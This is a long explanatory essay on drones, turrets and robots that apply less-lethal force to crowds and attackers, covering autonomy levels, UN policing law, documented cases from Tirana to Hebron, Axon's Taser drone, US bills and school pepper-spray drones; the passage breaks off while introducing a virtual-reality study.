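# Autonomous Machines in Crowd Control and the Case for Human Authorization of Force

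## Crowd policing, less-lethal weapons and degrees of autonomy

Crowd control is the work police do to keep order at assemblies, the legal word for gatherings such as protests, marches and vigils. When officers use force on a crowd, they mostly rely on less-lethal weapons, such as tear gas, rubber bullets, water cannon and Tasers, which stop or disperse people with a lower risk of death than firearms. For decades, a person within sight of the crowd held the launcher or threw the canister. Now some police forces also mount these weapons on drones. *Lethal in Disguise 2*, a report by Physicians for Human Rights and INCLO, an international network of civil liberties organizations, describes a growing use of remotely operated vehicles to watch protests and to fire on them. The experts INCLO interviewed agreed that no other development in crowd-control weapons over the preceding five years worried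 them more.

Software can already fly a drone to an address and keep a moving person in the camera's view. An engineer could also program it to choose the person and release the weapon. May police use such a machine on civilians? If a human has to decide first, what must that human decide?

### Weapons for one person, weapons for an area

"Less-lethal" is a relative term, because a weapon's danger depends on its design, how the officer uses it and how frail the person it hits is. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) points out in *The Use of Force in Law Enforcement Operations* (2022) that a plastic bullet can kill at close range, and so can tear gas in an enclosed space.

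Some of these weapons strike one person. A kinetic impact projectile is a round of rubber, plastic or foam, or a small bag of shot, that hurts by hitting without penetrating. In principle, the officer aims at a chosen person, but some cartridges scatter several pellets at once, so the officer can't control who gets hit.

A Taser, the best-known electric-shock weapon, uses compressed gas to fire barbed electrodes. When they catch on a person, the body closes the circuit, and the current causes severe pain and muscle contractions that often make the person fall. The pulses can exceed 50,000 volts before the circuit closes, but the average current is a few thousandths of an ampere or less. Manufacturers cite these figures to advertise the devices as non-lethal, though INCLO and Physicians for Human Rights warn that measured values can differ considerably from the advertised ones. Police seldom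 use shock weapons on crowds outside prisons, but riot police in India and the United States have carried shields that deliver a shock on contact.

Other weapons act on an area. Chemical irritants such as tear gas spread in a cloud that irritates the eyes, skin and airways of everyone inside it, and wind can carry the cloud to people well outside. Water cannon drive people back with a high-pressure jet. Acoustic devices emit very loud sound to carry spoken orders or to make it painful to stay. The US military also developed the Active Denial System, a truck-mounted heat ray that heats the skin with millimetre waves. American military police once asked to use it against protesters, but INCLO and Physicians for Human Rights found no record of anyone using it in an operation. They attribute this to its weight, its long warm-up time, and doubts about its safety and ethics.

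The line between weapons aimed at one person and weapons that affect an area is a little blurred. An officer can aim a small can of pepper spray at one face or fog a whole front row with a large one. But the law treats the two groups differently. ICNL's *General Comment No. 37*, the International Center for Not-for-Profit Law's guide to the United Nations standard on assemblies, gives the rule that police should use area weapons, such as tear gas and water cannon, only as a last resort, after a warning, and after people have had the chance to leave. The reason is that a cloud of gas reaches a medic as well as a man throwing stones.

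The weapons that are easiest to automate also reach the most bystanders. A drone needs only a set of coordinates and a time to drop gas. To hit one person with a projectile, it has to single out that person, track them as the crowd moves, and aim the shot accurately. If no human is to judge what the person is doing, software has to assess that too.

### One flight, five functions

It is more useful to ask which of a machine's functions run without a person than to label the whole machine autonomous or not, as people tend to do.

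Suppose a police force keeps a drone armed with pepper spray in a dock on a station roof, and a march two kilometres away turns rough. A dispatcher can launch the drone, or it can launch automatically when an emergency call comes in. A pilot can steer it there manually, or click on a map and let software plot the route around the buildings. If an operator then sees a man throwing bottles, the operator can follow him manually with the camera, or draw a box around him on the screen and let software track him. None of these steps uses force. The operator can then choose the man as the target, or software can flag people whose movements look like throwing and propose them as targets, or it can select one without the operator's approval. Finally, the operator can release the spray, or software can release it automatically when the man comes within range.

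Take-off, navigation, tracking, target choice and weapon release are five separate functions, and a designer can automate any of them and leave the rest to a person. The usual three labels sort the combinations:

- A remote-controlled machine has an operator at a distance who chooses the target and triggers the weapon.
- A semi-autonomous machine moves, tracks or proposes targets by software, while a person still triggers the weapon.
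- An autonomous machine, once someone has activated it, can select a target and apply force without a further human decision.

Lawyers also treat human control over targeting and force as the important distinction. *Defending the Boundary* (Brehm, 2017) describes autonomous weapon systems as ones that would detect, select and attack targets without further human intervention after activation. In a 2014 report excerpted in *Remotely Piloted Aircraft (Armed Drones) and Autonomous Weapons Systems*, Christof Heyns, then the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, contrasted such systems with armed drones, which have no pilot on board but whose operators on the ground still decide whom to target and when to release force.

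Whether a machine is an autonomous weapon therefore has little to do with how sophisticated it is. A drone can fly itself to a march and back without being an autonomous weapon, while a simple device bolted to a gatepost can be one if it sprays anyone who crosses a painted line.

Some arrangements are harder to place. The operator might mark the bottle-thrower and tell the drone to spray when it has a clear line. Forty seconds later it has one, but by then the man has dropped the bottle and is helping someone off the ground. A person chose him, yet nobody decided that he should be sprayed at that moment. Human authorization, in the strict sense, is a decision by an identified person, before force is used, that this force may be used on this target now, and the operator's decision has gone stale. Or a commander might approve a category in advance, say, anyone who climbs the fence. That is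 certainly a human decision, but software then picks the individuals, which makes the machine autonomous. With gas the target is a patch of ground and everybody on it, so a person who authorizes the release has to answer for all of them. (Whether that person also has the information, time and power to decide properly is the concern of a more demanding standard, meaningful human control.)

### The rules on police force

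The usual starting point is the United Nations' *Basic Principles on the Use of Force and Firearms* (1990), which a UN crime congress adopted in Havana. Human rights bodies have relied on them widely to judge whether police used force arbitrarily, as the ICRC notes, although they do not bind states as a treaty does. *General Comment 37 on the Right of Peaceful Assembly* (2020), by the UN Human Rights Committee, which oversees the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, sets out how the right to assemble constrains police. It requires any use of force to meet five principles: legality, necessity, proportionality, precaution and non-discrimination. Those who use force must also be accountable for each use.

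Legality requires a state to set out in advance who may use force, when and how. The Committee considers a law that simply lets officers use "all necessary force" to disperse a crowd too loose. Necessity requires officers to try non-violent means first, unless these would plainly fail, and then to use the least force that will work. It also requires them to stop using force on a violent person once they have safely seized that person.

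Proportionality is a separate test from necessity, though people often confuse the two. The least force that would work can still be too much. If the only way to stop a man spraying paint on a wall were to fire a projectile at his head, police would have to let him continue. They must weigh the harm to him as well as to anyone nearby.

Precaution applies mostly before the event. Commanders have to plan operations to avoid force if possible, and the Committee wants independent tests of every weapon, including less-lethal ones, and specific training for the officers who carry them. Non-discrimination forbids police to treat one group of marchers more roughly than another because of who they are, and the Committee asks police to watch for discriminatory effects when they introduce new technologies. Accountability applies afterwards. Officers report injuries, independent authorities review them,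 and governments must punish abusive force as a crime. Superiors are also responsible if they knew or should have known of unlawful force and did not do all they could to stop it.

These protections still apply when a crowd gathers unlawfully. Under the Basic Principles, police dispersing an unlawful but non-violent assembly must avoid force or, if that is not practicable, keep it to the minimum.

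Both supporters and critics of armed police machines can cite the Basic Principles. Principle 2 urges governments to develop non-lethal incapacitating weapons so that police have less cause to use deadlier ones. Principle 3 calls for careful evaluation of the danger such weapons pose to uninvolved people, and for control of their use. The document also calls for officials with suitable moral and psychological qualities. It protects an officer who properly refuses an order to use force, and rejects obedience to orders as a defence for one who knowingly carried out a manifestly unlawful order and could have refused. But it does not consider machines that decide to use force, so it does not say who counts as the official when software releases tear gas.

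Much of the writing on autonomous weapons concerns war, and its conclusions do not carry over directly to policing because the rules for attacking combatants are different. Gaggioli (2013), in *The Use of Force in Armed Conflicts*, compares the two sets of rules. In war, soldiers are presumed to need force against enemy combatants, while police may use it only as a last resort. Proportionality in war limits only harm to civilians near a target, which must not be excessive relative to the military advantage, whereas in policing it also takes the suspect's life into account. Precaution means sparing civilians in war, but in policing it means avoiding force altogether where possible. Even during a war, soldiers facing rioting civilians must use a graduated response, according to the ICRC. The law of war is stricter on tear gas, which it bans as a means of fighting although police may use it,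 a difference that *Permitted for law enforcement purposes but prohibited in the conduct of hostilities* (2016) defends. Brehm draws the main consequence for machines. The law of war sometimes allows attacks on people as members of a category, which leaves some room for a weapon that recognizes the category, but human rights law leaves very little because it requires a reason to use force on the particular person.

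### Three positions

In 2013 Heyns predicted that some states would want armed drones for crowd control, in another report excerpted in *Remotely Piloted Aircraft (Armed Drones) and Autonomous Weapons Systems*. Six years later, members of the UN Human Rights Committee discussed autonomous systems that could deliver lethal or less-lethal force. They agreed that no such systems were available yet but that the draft general comment should still prohibit using them at assemblies, according to UN Geneva's *Human Rights Committee Concludes the First Reading of Its Draft General Comment* (2019).

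There are three broad positions on arming police machines. Under the most permissive, machines could use less-lethal force without a human decision each time, provided they followed the rules that bind officers. Under the middle position, police machines could carry weapons, but an identified person would have to authorize each use. Under the strictest, police machines could not carry weapons, even if a person steered the machine and fired the weapon.

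The choice among them depends not only on legal principle but also on five questions, some of fact and some of judgement. How badly do less-lethal weapons injure people in crowds? If the injuries are mostly slight, a machine's mistakes do less harm. Does force from a distance calm a crowd or inflame it? Can software distinguish a person whom police may lawfully target from the person next to them? Does an operator who approves a machine's proposals control what it does, or just approve them without thinking? And who is responsible if a police machine wrongfully injures someone?

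## Machines that carry force into crowds today

Most documented cases involve drones armed with tear gas. The latest is from Tirana, Albania.

### Tirana, November 2026

On 28 November 2026, Albania's Independence Day, thousands of people gathered in Tirana to demand that Prime Minister Edi Rama resign. The march began peacefully, according to ABC News' *Clashes erupt in Albania's capital* (2026). Then small masked groups broke away and smashed ministry windows, and protesters threw rocks and Molotov cocktails. Police used water cannon and tear gas to push them back.

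According to Militarnyi's *Albanian Police Use Drones to Disperse Anti-Government Protests* (2026), police flew drones over Skanderbeg Square, Tirana's main square, and dropped tear gas canisters on demonstrators. Sula (2026), in *À Tirana, des drones largueurs de gaz lacrymogène pour réprimer la contestation*, reported that Albanian police had never done this before. Burimi (2026), in *Shqipëria, vendi i parë në Evropë që thyen tabunë*, called Albania the first country in Europe to use tear-gas drones, though there seems to be no register that would settle the claim.

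The journalist Eni Ferhati said the drones dropped six canisters, flew back to the roofs of ministries to load six more, and returned to the crowd. Ferhati is the only source for the number and the rooftop reloading, but the drops are much better supported. Militarnyi published a photograph of the falling gas, and the Albanian newspaper Gazeta Telegraf also reported, in *Jo vetëm nga toka, policia hedh gaz lotsjellës edhe me dron*, that police had spread irritant over the crowd by drone. If Ferhati is right, police could keep gassing the middle of a large square for as long as they had canisters and charged batteries, without an officer going near it.

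Police should warn a crowd before they use an area weapon so that people have a chance to leave, but Gazeta Shqip's *Teknologji izraelite për hedhjen e gazit lotsjellës ndaj protestuesve?* carried reports from the scene that police gave no warning before using the drones. The newspaper pointed out that the crowd also included peaceful protesters, journalists and passers-by. The canisters are also hard objects, and Oslobođenje's *Sukobi u Tirani na Dan nezavisnosti* (2026) relayed social-media posts warning that they could hit people if released directly overhead.

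24 ore's *Dronët me gaz lotsjellës* (2026) reports that by about four in the afternoon the protesters had withdrawn to Skanderbeg Square while a police truck kept spraying water. Police may use force only while it is necessary, so if drones gassed people who had already pulled back, the police would have to explain why the gas was still necessary. They might be able to, since a crowd can retreat and regroup, and some people in this one had thrown firebombs.

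Hospitals treated 61 people after the clashes on 28 November, and five were still there the next day. Those figures cover all causes of injury, including stones, water cannon and gas fired from the ground, and nobody has published a count of people hurt by the drones. OBCT's *Protests in Albania, Tirana is burning*, which covers that weekend's two demonstrations, mentions a protester in critical condition, but that injury has not been tied to the drones either.

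The best clue to the equipment is a photograph of a device from a drone that came down during the protest. Its circuit board carries the name SPECRYS and serial number 304. Gazeta Shqip linked the name to an Israeli company that makes systems for dropping tear gas from drones. It asked the police when they had bought the equipment, under which contract, and how many units they owned. It also asked which protocol and legal basis allow officers to drop gas on a crowd from the air.

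Those last questions matter most for human authorization, but the early coverage contains no official answer to them and does not identify any official as having approved the drops. The Freedom Party, an opposition group, asked parliament to set up a commission of inquiry into police conduct, according to a headline beside Burimi's article.

It is also unclear how much of the operation ran on software. Many commercial drones can fly back to a stored position without a pilot, so the trips to the rooftops may have been automatic, but they may equally have been manual. Albanian police already had some experience of flying drones over protests. In October, Gashi's *Rrëzohet droni i policisë, efektivët ndërhyjnë me “mish e shpirt”* described a police observation drone that came down on a Tirana boulevard during a demonstration, and officers who rushed in to recover it. There is no evidence that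 software chose where or when to drop the gas in November.

### Earlier tear-gas drones: Gaza and Haryana

24 ore accused the Albanian police of copying what Israeli police had done in Gaza. Israeli forces were using tear-gas drones there by March 2018, when Palestinians began the Great March of Return, months of protests along the boundary fence. The Border Police, a branch of the Israeli police, operated some of them. The drones carried canisters across the fence and dropped them on people whom launchers on the Israeli side could not easily reach. Border Police commanders said this kept their officers out of danger.

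According to public descriptions, a remote operator flew the drone and released the canisters. The descriptions include little about what the flight software did, and they don't establish how well an operator watching from above could tell the people near the fence from the families, medics and reporters further back.

Israeli forces used rifles as well as drones at the Gaza demonstrations. A United Nations commission of inquiry found that they killed 189 Palestinians there between the end of March and the end of December 2018, 183 of them with live ammunition. These deaths give little support to the hope that police who have less-lethal machines will shoot fewer people, but they don't refute it, since nobody knows how many people the soldiers would have shot without the drones.

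Israeli police later used the same method in a city, dropping tear gas from a drone during clashes at the al-Aqsa mosque compound in Jerusalem in April 2022.

On 13 February 2024, police in the northern Indian state of Haryana used drones to drop tear-gas shells on protesting farmers. Thousands of farmers from neighbouring Punjab were marching on Delhi to demand guaranteed crop prices, and Haryana had blocked the highway at Shambhu, on the border between the two states, with concrete and barbed wire. Police also fired tear gas from behind the barricades. Indian news organizations described it as the first time police in the country had used drones to drop tear gas. Some farmers flew kites to try to snag the drones' rotors with the strings.

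Punjab's officials objected that the drones had crossed into their state. The administration of Patiala, the district on the Punjab side, asked its counterpart in Haryana to stop sending them over. Haryana's home minister, Anil Vij, defended the police. A police line can't easily advance into another jurisdiction without somebody noticing and giving an order, but a drone can cover the same distance in seconds. Officials at Shambhu therefore disputed which state's police had authority over the people exposed to the gas, a separate question from whether the gas was justified.

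As in Gaza, the reports describe drones under human control but don't specify which parts of the flight were automatic. There is no reliable figure for injuries from the drones alone, because police at Shambhu also fired large amounts of gas and other munitions from the ground.

All three forces seem to have used drones mainly for their reach. An officer with a hand-held launcher can gas the people nearest the police line, who are often the ones confronting it. A drone can gas the middle or back of the crowd, where an officer on the ground may not be able to see what people are doing.

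### The turret at Hebron

In September 2022 the newspaper *Haaretz* reported that the Israeli army had installed a remote-controlled weapon turret above a checkpoint on Shuhada Street in Hebron, a city in the occupied West Bank where Palestinians often clash with soldiers. The turret, made by the Israeli company Smart Shooter, can fire tear gas, stun grenades and sponge-tipped bullets, a type of kinetic impact projectile. The army said that it was testing the turret for remote crowd dispersal and that the turret would not fire live ammunition.

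The drones automate flight, but the turret is stationary, and its software instead processes the camera image to keep the weapon on a moving target. A soldier at a screen picks the target and the munition, according to the company, so the turret is semi-autonomous.

With Smart Shooter's rifle sights, a person authorizes the shot and software controls exactly when it is fired. The shooter marks a target in the sight, the software locks on and calculates where the target will be, and the shooter squeezes the trigger. The rifle does not fire until the software predicts a hit. The shooter's decision can't become outdated in a fraction of a second, but it could during a longer delay. Public reports don't establish whether the turret in Hebron times its less-lethal shots this way.

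Published accounts give little detail about what the Hebron turret has fired. The evidence that such turrets have been used on crowds comes mostly from the nearby al-Aroub refugee camp, where the army had put two similar turrets on a guard tower. Witnesses there told the Associated Press in November 2022 that the turrets fired tear gas and sponge-tipped bullets when young protesters threw stones and firebombs at soldiers. Although soldiers operate these machines, the rules of policing apply when they are used against civilians throwing stones.

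A turret can aim at one person, which the tear-gas drones cannot do. In principle that suits human rights law better, but if the tracking software switches from a stone-thrower to a woman who has just run past him, and the operator doesn't notice, the sponge round hits her.

### Police robots in China

Chinese companies have advertised armed ground robots for years, but advertisements don't prove that the robots have been deployed. In 2016 developers in China presented AnBot, a wheeled, egg-shaped security robot with an electric-shock device that an operator could trigger remotely. Later that year it began to patrol an airport terminal in Shenzhen, though this doesn't show that anyone has used the shock device on a crowd.

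The RT-G, a newer machine made by the Chinese company Logon Technology, is a heavy sphere that rolls on land and floats on water. In late 2024, videos showed one rolling beside police officers on a shopping street in Wenzhou, in eastern China. The company says it can travel at 35 kilometres an hour, recognize and chase suspects, and carry a net launcher or tear gas sprayer.

The videos support the claims that the robot exists and that police have patrolled with it, but no confirmed report shows that it has used its nets or gas on people. The makers' descriptions are also vague about the most important function. A robot that recognizes a suspect and follows him has automated tracking and may also propose targets, but a buyer can't tell from this whether an officer must approve firing the net.

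In 2014 the South African company Desert Wolf offered a drone with four paintball barrels that could fire pepper balls at crowds, and announced a sale of 25 to a mining company. In 2015 the police of Lucknow, in northern India, said they had bought drones to spray pepper on unruly crowds. Both announcements show demand for such machines, but an order or a test flight is weak evidence that police later used them at a protest.

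### Drone-as-first-responder programmes

The most automated police drones are generally unarmed. In a drone-as-first-responder programme, a police force keeps drones in weatherproof docks on rooftops around a city. When an emergency call comes in, a dispatcher or pilot sends the nearest drone to the address, and it takes off and plots its own route. A pilot, possibly several kilometres away, watches the video and takes over the camera or the controls when the drone arrives. The drone then flies back to its dock and recharges.

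Police in Chula Vista, California, started the first well-known programme of this kind in 2018. At first, a person on the roof launched the drone and watched the sky, but docks and better sensors have since removed much of that work. The main obstacle was American aviation law, which ordinarily requires a pilot or an observer to keep a drone in sight. To fly one across a city from a desk, a police force needs a waiver from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). The FAA made these waivers much quicker to obtain in 2025, and by February 2026 more than 1,000 US agencies had them.

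Automation that handles the steering also lets one pilot supervise several drones at once. When the drones carry only cameras, a pilot with divided attention will usually just miss a detail. If the drones were armed, the pilot would have to judge several scenes at once and decide whether to use force in each.

These drones carry cameras, often with thermal imaging, and sometimes a loudspeaker or medical supplies. Since 2018, federal law has forbidden flying a drone with a "dangerous weapon" attached unless the aviation agency authorizes it. The waivers for long-distance flight therefore don't permit arming the drones, although it is less clear that every less-lethal device would count as a dangerous weapon.

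Unarmed drones belong in this section because police forces that fly them already have the docks, trained pilots, network links and permissions that an armed fleet would need. A force that wanted tear gas over a march within two minutes of a call would only have to add a payload and a rule for releasing it. Companies have already proposed armed drones, including Axon's Taser drone and armed drones for schools.

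Police have also used ground robots to apply force. In Dallas in 2016, officers killed a gunman by detonating explosives on a remote-controlled robot, and San Francisco's legislators later debated whether to allow similar uses. These cases concerned lethal force against individual suspects, with officers making the decision, rather than crowd dispersal.

### Which functions run without a person

The table sorts the main systems by function. "Undisclosed" means that public reports don't settle the point.

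| System | Weapon | Movement | Tracking of people | Choice of target | Release | Use on a crowd |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tirana drones, 2026 | Tear gas canisters | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Yes |
| Gaza drones, 2018 | Tear gas canisters | Remote pilot, with undisclosed software help | No reported automation | Operator | Operator | Yes |
| Haryana drones, 2024 | Tear gas shells | Remote pilot, with undisclosed software help | No reported automation | Operator, as far as reported | Operator, as far as reported | Yes |
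| Hebron and al-Aroub turrets, 2022 | Tear gas, stun grenades, sponge-tipped bullets | Fixed in place | Software | Operator | Operator; software may time the shot | Yes at al-Aroub, according to witnesses |
| AnBot, 2016 | Electric-shock device | Partly software | Partly software, according to its developers | Undisclosed | Operator | No confirmed case |
| RT-G, 2024 | Net launcher or tear gas, according to its makers | Partly software | Software, according to its makers | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | No confirmed case |
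| Drone-as-first-responder fleets | Generally none | Mostly software | Software on some models | Does not apply | Does not apply | No weapon to use |

There is no confirmed case of a machine releasing a weapon on a protest without a human decision. The record is weakest for Tirana, where the police have not publicly explained how the drones worked or who gave the order.

Technical difficulty is a poor explanation for the absence of autonomous machines that use force on crowds, at least for tear gas. Farmers can already buy crop-spraying drones that follow a programmed route and open and close their nozzles at set positions. Police could release gas over a square in the same way.

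## The case for machines that use less-lethal force

People who want to arm police machines mostly have a gunman in mind rather than a crowd, but their main argument could apply to both. Officers who fear for their lives may use more force than they need to, and a machine has no life to defend. The Droning Company quotes Justin Marston, whose company sells pepper-spraying drones to schools, as saying that a drone that gets shot is "just a lump of plastic".

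### Why a machine might use less force

*Armed Drones and Ethical Policing* (Enemark, 2021) makes this argument for drones that an officer controls from a distance. Police have sometimes shot people who made a sudden movement and turned out to be reaching for a phone. An officer standing in front of the person may feel unable to wait and see what they pull out, but one watching through a drone's camera can wait, at least if nobody else is in danger. Enemark cites Northern Ireland, where police used force far less after they received body-length shields and fireproof overalls. A drone would protect officers further by letting them stay at a distance.

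The same reasoning applies to a police line at a march. Officers who have had bottles thrown at them for an hour may charge or fire because they are hurt, scared or angry. A machine in front of them could withstand the bottles, repeat a warning through its loudspeaker and do nothing else until somebody was in real danger.

A machine would also have fewer legal grounds for using force than an officer has. Sinclair (2018) points out in *Proposed Rules to Determine the Legal Use of Autonomous and Semi-Autonomous Platforms* that self-defence can't justify force by a robot, or by an operator who is somewhere else. That leaves the defence of other people and the arrest of a dangerous fugitive. An officer may be entitled to respond to a bottle thrown at their head, but a bottle that hits a robot only damages property.

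A machine might also aim better. A stabilized mount doesn't shake, and software could block any shot that would hit a head or that has a bystander behind it. The machine can store the video, the operator's commands and the time of each shot, so an investigator can later see what the operator saw. These benefits depend on good design, and recordings help an injured person only if the police have to hand them over.

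Another hope is that machines would replace guns. In 2015 North Dakota allowed its police to fly drones with weapons such as Tasers, tear gas and rubber bullets. The Conversation's *Armed police drones* argued that this might reduce deaths, at a time when American police had killed 779 people that year. If a drone can stop a man with a knife, no officer has to get close enough to need to shoot him in self-defence.

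Distance also has drawbacks, which Enemark takes seriously. An officer on the spot can push someone with an open palm, hold their arm or handcuff them, and can arrest a person who surrenders. A drone can talk, but its mildest physical option is a spray, a shock or a projectile. It may therefore wait longer than an officer would and then use more force.

Remote officers also might not stay both calm and careful. In *‘Drones for good’*, a study of the Dutch national police drone team, officers described feeling emotionally distant from the core of their job, to serve and protect, although they remained strongly committed to its values. Sinclair sees the opposite danger, that operators benefit less from being away from the scene the more vividly their equipment puts them there.

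### Remote control or autonomy

The benefit Enemark describes comes from a calmer human decision, so remote control is enough to achieve it. He rejects using drones to punish suspects by killing them and considers only their use to protect people under attack. His clearest example of a justified use is against a lone sniper firing from a tall building at a crowd below, with no bystanders near the sniper.

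Sinclair goes further and accepts some autonomy. He proposes an "inverse relationship between autonomy and lethality", so that the less a human decides, the less dangerous the weapon must be. A remote-controlled or semi-autonomous device with a human partner on patrol could use whatever force an officer could, including deadly force. An autonomous device, also working beside a human, could use only weapons such as a Taser or pepper spray, not a gun. High-flying drones that circle a city could not use force.

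Sinclair's legal argument starts from *Graham v. Connor* (1989), in which the US Supreme Court held that police force must be reasonable from the perspective of an officer on the scene. Courts consider how serious the offence is, whether the suspect poses an immediate threat, and whether the suspect is resisting or trying to escape. Sinclair reasons that an operator with good sensors and a fast video link could judge all three, perhaps with help from the partner. Enemark mentions a stricter reading, under which an officer who isn't on the scene can't use this defence.

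For autonomous devices, Sinclair assumes that software will be able to judge a scene at least as well as a human patrol officer. He then adapts principles that the scholar Alan Schuller wrote for military weapons. Under the adapted principles, a robot may be unpredictable in some respects, provided this is reasonably unlikely to make it act unlawfully. Restrictions can also compensate for its weaknesses. Programmers can make it do nothing unless the situation meets every condition for force, and the human partner can interrupt it.

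Sinclair worries that existing law is too permissive about robots with guns, because a court might one day find a robot's deadly shot reasonable. He would add a test that weighs the benefit to society against the risk. He concludes that, for now, this test rules out autonomous police devices with weapons built to kill.

The argument for autonomy depends almost entirely on the assumption that software can judge a scene as well as an officer. If it can, it would be odd to forbid a robot to use pepper spray. Otherwise, a milder weapon reduces the harm from the robot's mistakes but doesn't help it identify who threw a bottle. Sinclair's reasonableness standard is also American, and it generally gives police more room to use force than the UN tests of necessity and proportionality.

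### Axon's Taser drone

The best-known proposal came from Axon, the American company that makes the Taser. Its staff had discussed the idea with police since at least 2016, when the company was still called Taser International. Enemark reports that, after the Dallas robot killing, police asked the company whether an autonomous vehicle could carry a Taser.

Rick Smith, Axon's founder and chief executive, made a version of this case in a book, *The End of Killing*, and in a graphic novel. According to *Ethics Team Scuttles Taser Drone*, the proposed Taser drone would launch automatically when a microphone with AI software detected gunfire, and the system would alert security staff and the police. Under Smith's published principles, a human would still decide whether to use force.

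Axon's ethics board of outside experts could advise the company but not overrule it. In spring 2022 the board considered a small trial in which police would use a Taser drone only where it might save an officer from having to fire a gun. Members voted 8–4 against it, according to the Policing Project's *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (2022). They knew Axon might go ahead anyway, so they also pressed for strict controls on any trial and began work on a public report.

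On 24 May a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas. On 2 June Smith announced a much larger plan, in which Axon would develop Taser drones, station them in schools and other likely targets, and surround those places with cameras streaming live video. Smith said that after such shootings "we get stuck in fruitless debates" and need better solutions (AI News, 2022). He wanted to start building the drones immediately while holding a public discussion of their ethics (Barrett, 2022, *The CEO behind Taser proposed installing shock-drones to stop school shootings*).

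The board's chair, Barry Friedman, told The Markup (2023) that he had "begged" Smith not to announce the plan without consulting the board. On 6 June nine of its 12 or 13 members (accounts differ) resigned. In their joint statement they said little about the danger of the shock itself, and objected instead that constant surveillance would harm communities of colour and others whom police already watch too closely. They also thought the drones had "no realistic chance" of solving the problem of mass shootings and would distract from better answers. Axon had broken its commitment to consult them, and many of them thought the way it did so traded on the tragedies at Uvalde and Buffalo.

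Axon then said it had paused the project, as Government Fleet's *Axon Pauses Development of Active Shooter Response Drone* (2022) reported. It said the announcement had been an attempt to start a conversation. The company later bought a maker of military drones, according to The Markup. In 2026 the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, still described the Taser drone as paused.

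The vote before Uvalde is more telling than the resignations because the trial was about as favourable a case as supporters could ask for. Police would have used the drone only in place of a gun, yet two-thirds of the voters advised against the trial. The statement doesn't include their detailed reasons, and a vote can't show whether the drone would have saved lives.

### Two bills in Congress

Three years later, members of Congress proposed a legal route for such drones. Troy Nehls, a Texas Republican, introduced H.R. 3598, the *Deescalation Drone Pilot Program Act of 2025*, in the House on 23 May 2025. Jim Justice, a West Virginia Republican, introduced the nearly identical S. 4309, the *Deescalation Drone Pilot Program Act of 2026*, in the Senate on 15 April 2026.

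Both bills would have the FAA run a pilot programme on drones with nonlethal weapons, report the results, and then begin writing rules under which police could get approval to use these drones. The bills reaffirm the federal ban on drones with dangerous weapons, but they would let approved police drones carry some nonlethal devices that may meet the legal definition of a dangerous weapon.

Police could use the drones only in an "active shooter event", in which somebody is unlawfully killing people, or trying to, with a firearm or explosives. Responding must involve a significant risk to life, and the attacker must be likely to remain a threat unless police use force immediately. A student with a knife doesn't meet this definition, and neither does a crowd throwing stones. But the weapons laws that the bills refer to also cover firebombs, so a protester who tried to kill officers with a Molotov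 cocktail might meet it.

The definition of a nonlethal weapon depends mostly on its purpose. The designers must intend the weapon to incapacitate people or disable property immediately, to minimize deaths, permanent injuries and unwanted damage, and to have reversible effects. The bills don't set a maximum injury rate or limit police to weapons that affect one person at a time, although the pilot programme would have to work out how to review and validate each weapon.

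The bills require even less of operators. The programme must "address" training and safety protocols, but the aviation agency decides their content. Law enforcement must operate the drone, but no clause requires a person to choose the target or trigger the weapon, and the drone may carry targeting sensors. An officer who launched a drone and left the rest to its software might still count as operating it.

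Senator Jim Justice argued that the drones would protect officers without deadly force. His announcement described a wider purpose than his bill does. It gave a hostage-taking as an example, but the bill's definition doesn't cover a hostage-taker who isn't trying to kill anyone.

Each bill went to a committee when its sponsor introduced it, and neither text records any later step. Each will lapse when this Congress ends in early January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first.

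### Pepper-spray drones in schools

Some schools are adopting drones without waiting for Congress. Mithril Defense, a company in Austin, Texas, runs a school drone system under the name Campus Guardian Angel. By summer 2026 it had arrangements for at least nine schools (three in Florida, five in Georgia and one in Colorado), according to *Schools are adding pepper-spraying drones to help combat active shooters* (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). LaGrone (2026) reported in *Thousands of Florida students head back to school with drones on campus* that Florida was the first state to fund and test drones inside school buildings. Deltona High School, the first school to install them, has about 1,700 students and planned to have 39 drones (Blad, 2026).

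A teacher raises the alarm with a phone app or panic button. Staff at an operations centre in Texas see the school's camera feeds laid over a 3D model of the building, and a pilot there flies a drone towards the attacker. The Colorado Sun (2026) reported that the company aims to launch the drone within five seconds, reach the attacker within 15 and end the attack within a minute.

In Central Florida Public Media's *Three Florida school districts to test drones to protect against active shooters* (2025), Marston described the order in which force is used. The drone first sounds a siren, and the attacker hears an order to drop the gun and surrender. If that fails, the pilot uses pepper spray. The pilot can also ram the attacker with the drone, which weighs 2.5 pounds (1.1 kilograms) and can hit at 60 miles an hour. A collision at that speed carries about 400 joules, more than three times the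 energy of a fast baseball pitch. According to DroneXL (2026), a trained operator decides when to talk, spray and strike, so the system is remote-controlled and a human authorizes each use of force.

Remote drone pilots could use sirens, strobe lights and pepper gel at Deltona by October, according to *Could drones stop a school shooter?* (Roebuck, 2026). The Inquirer noted in July that the company had tested the drones in simulations but never used them in a real shooting. Florida had still approved another $564,000 for them, on top of the $557,000 for its first pilot program.

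The state plans to count violent incidents, measure response times and ask students, parents and staff whether they feel safer. The trial is unlikely to show whether the drones can stop a gunman, because school shootings are rare and the three schools will probably not have one during that time.

The school security consultant Curtis Lavarello told the Inquirer that a drone pilot might hit a fleeing student or mistake a police officer for the shooter. EFF warned that a gunman who fires at a small moving drone may hit the people running away behind it. It also said that the public demonstrations mostly show drones crashing into stationary mannequins. According to The Washington Times (2025), the drones can't get through locked doors like those at Uvalde. In *What Do Texas Schools Think About Armed Drones for Security?*, Magill (2025) found that two Texas school districts were interested in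 the drones but not in the weapons.

False alarms are also a weak point. The company relies on school police officers to confirm a threat, but its staff also listen to how the teacher sounds. Its tactical operations director told The Colorado Sun that "frantic and screaming" is a strong sign that the alarm is real, but a teacher who has mistaken a bang in the corridor for a gunshot may scream too.

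Marston told the Inquirer that the drones would not break up a schoolyard fight but could intervene if a student pulled a knife. Such a student may well be a deadly threat, but this is a wider use than the two bills would allow police.

### A virtual-reality experiment

The best evidence that a machine could hinder a gunman comes from a simulation with unarmed robots. In *Studying the Effects of Robot Intervention on School Shooters in Virtual Reality*, McClurg (2025) analysed data from 150 male university students and staff who played a shooter in a virtual copy of Columbine High School. Each had five minutes to shoot as many simulated people as possible.

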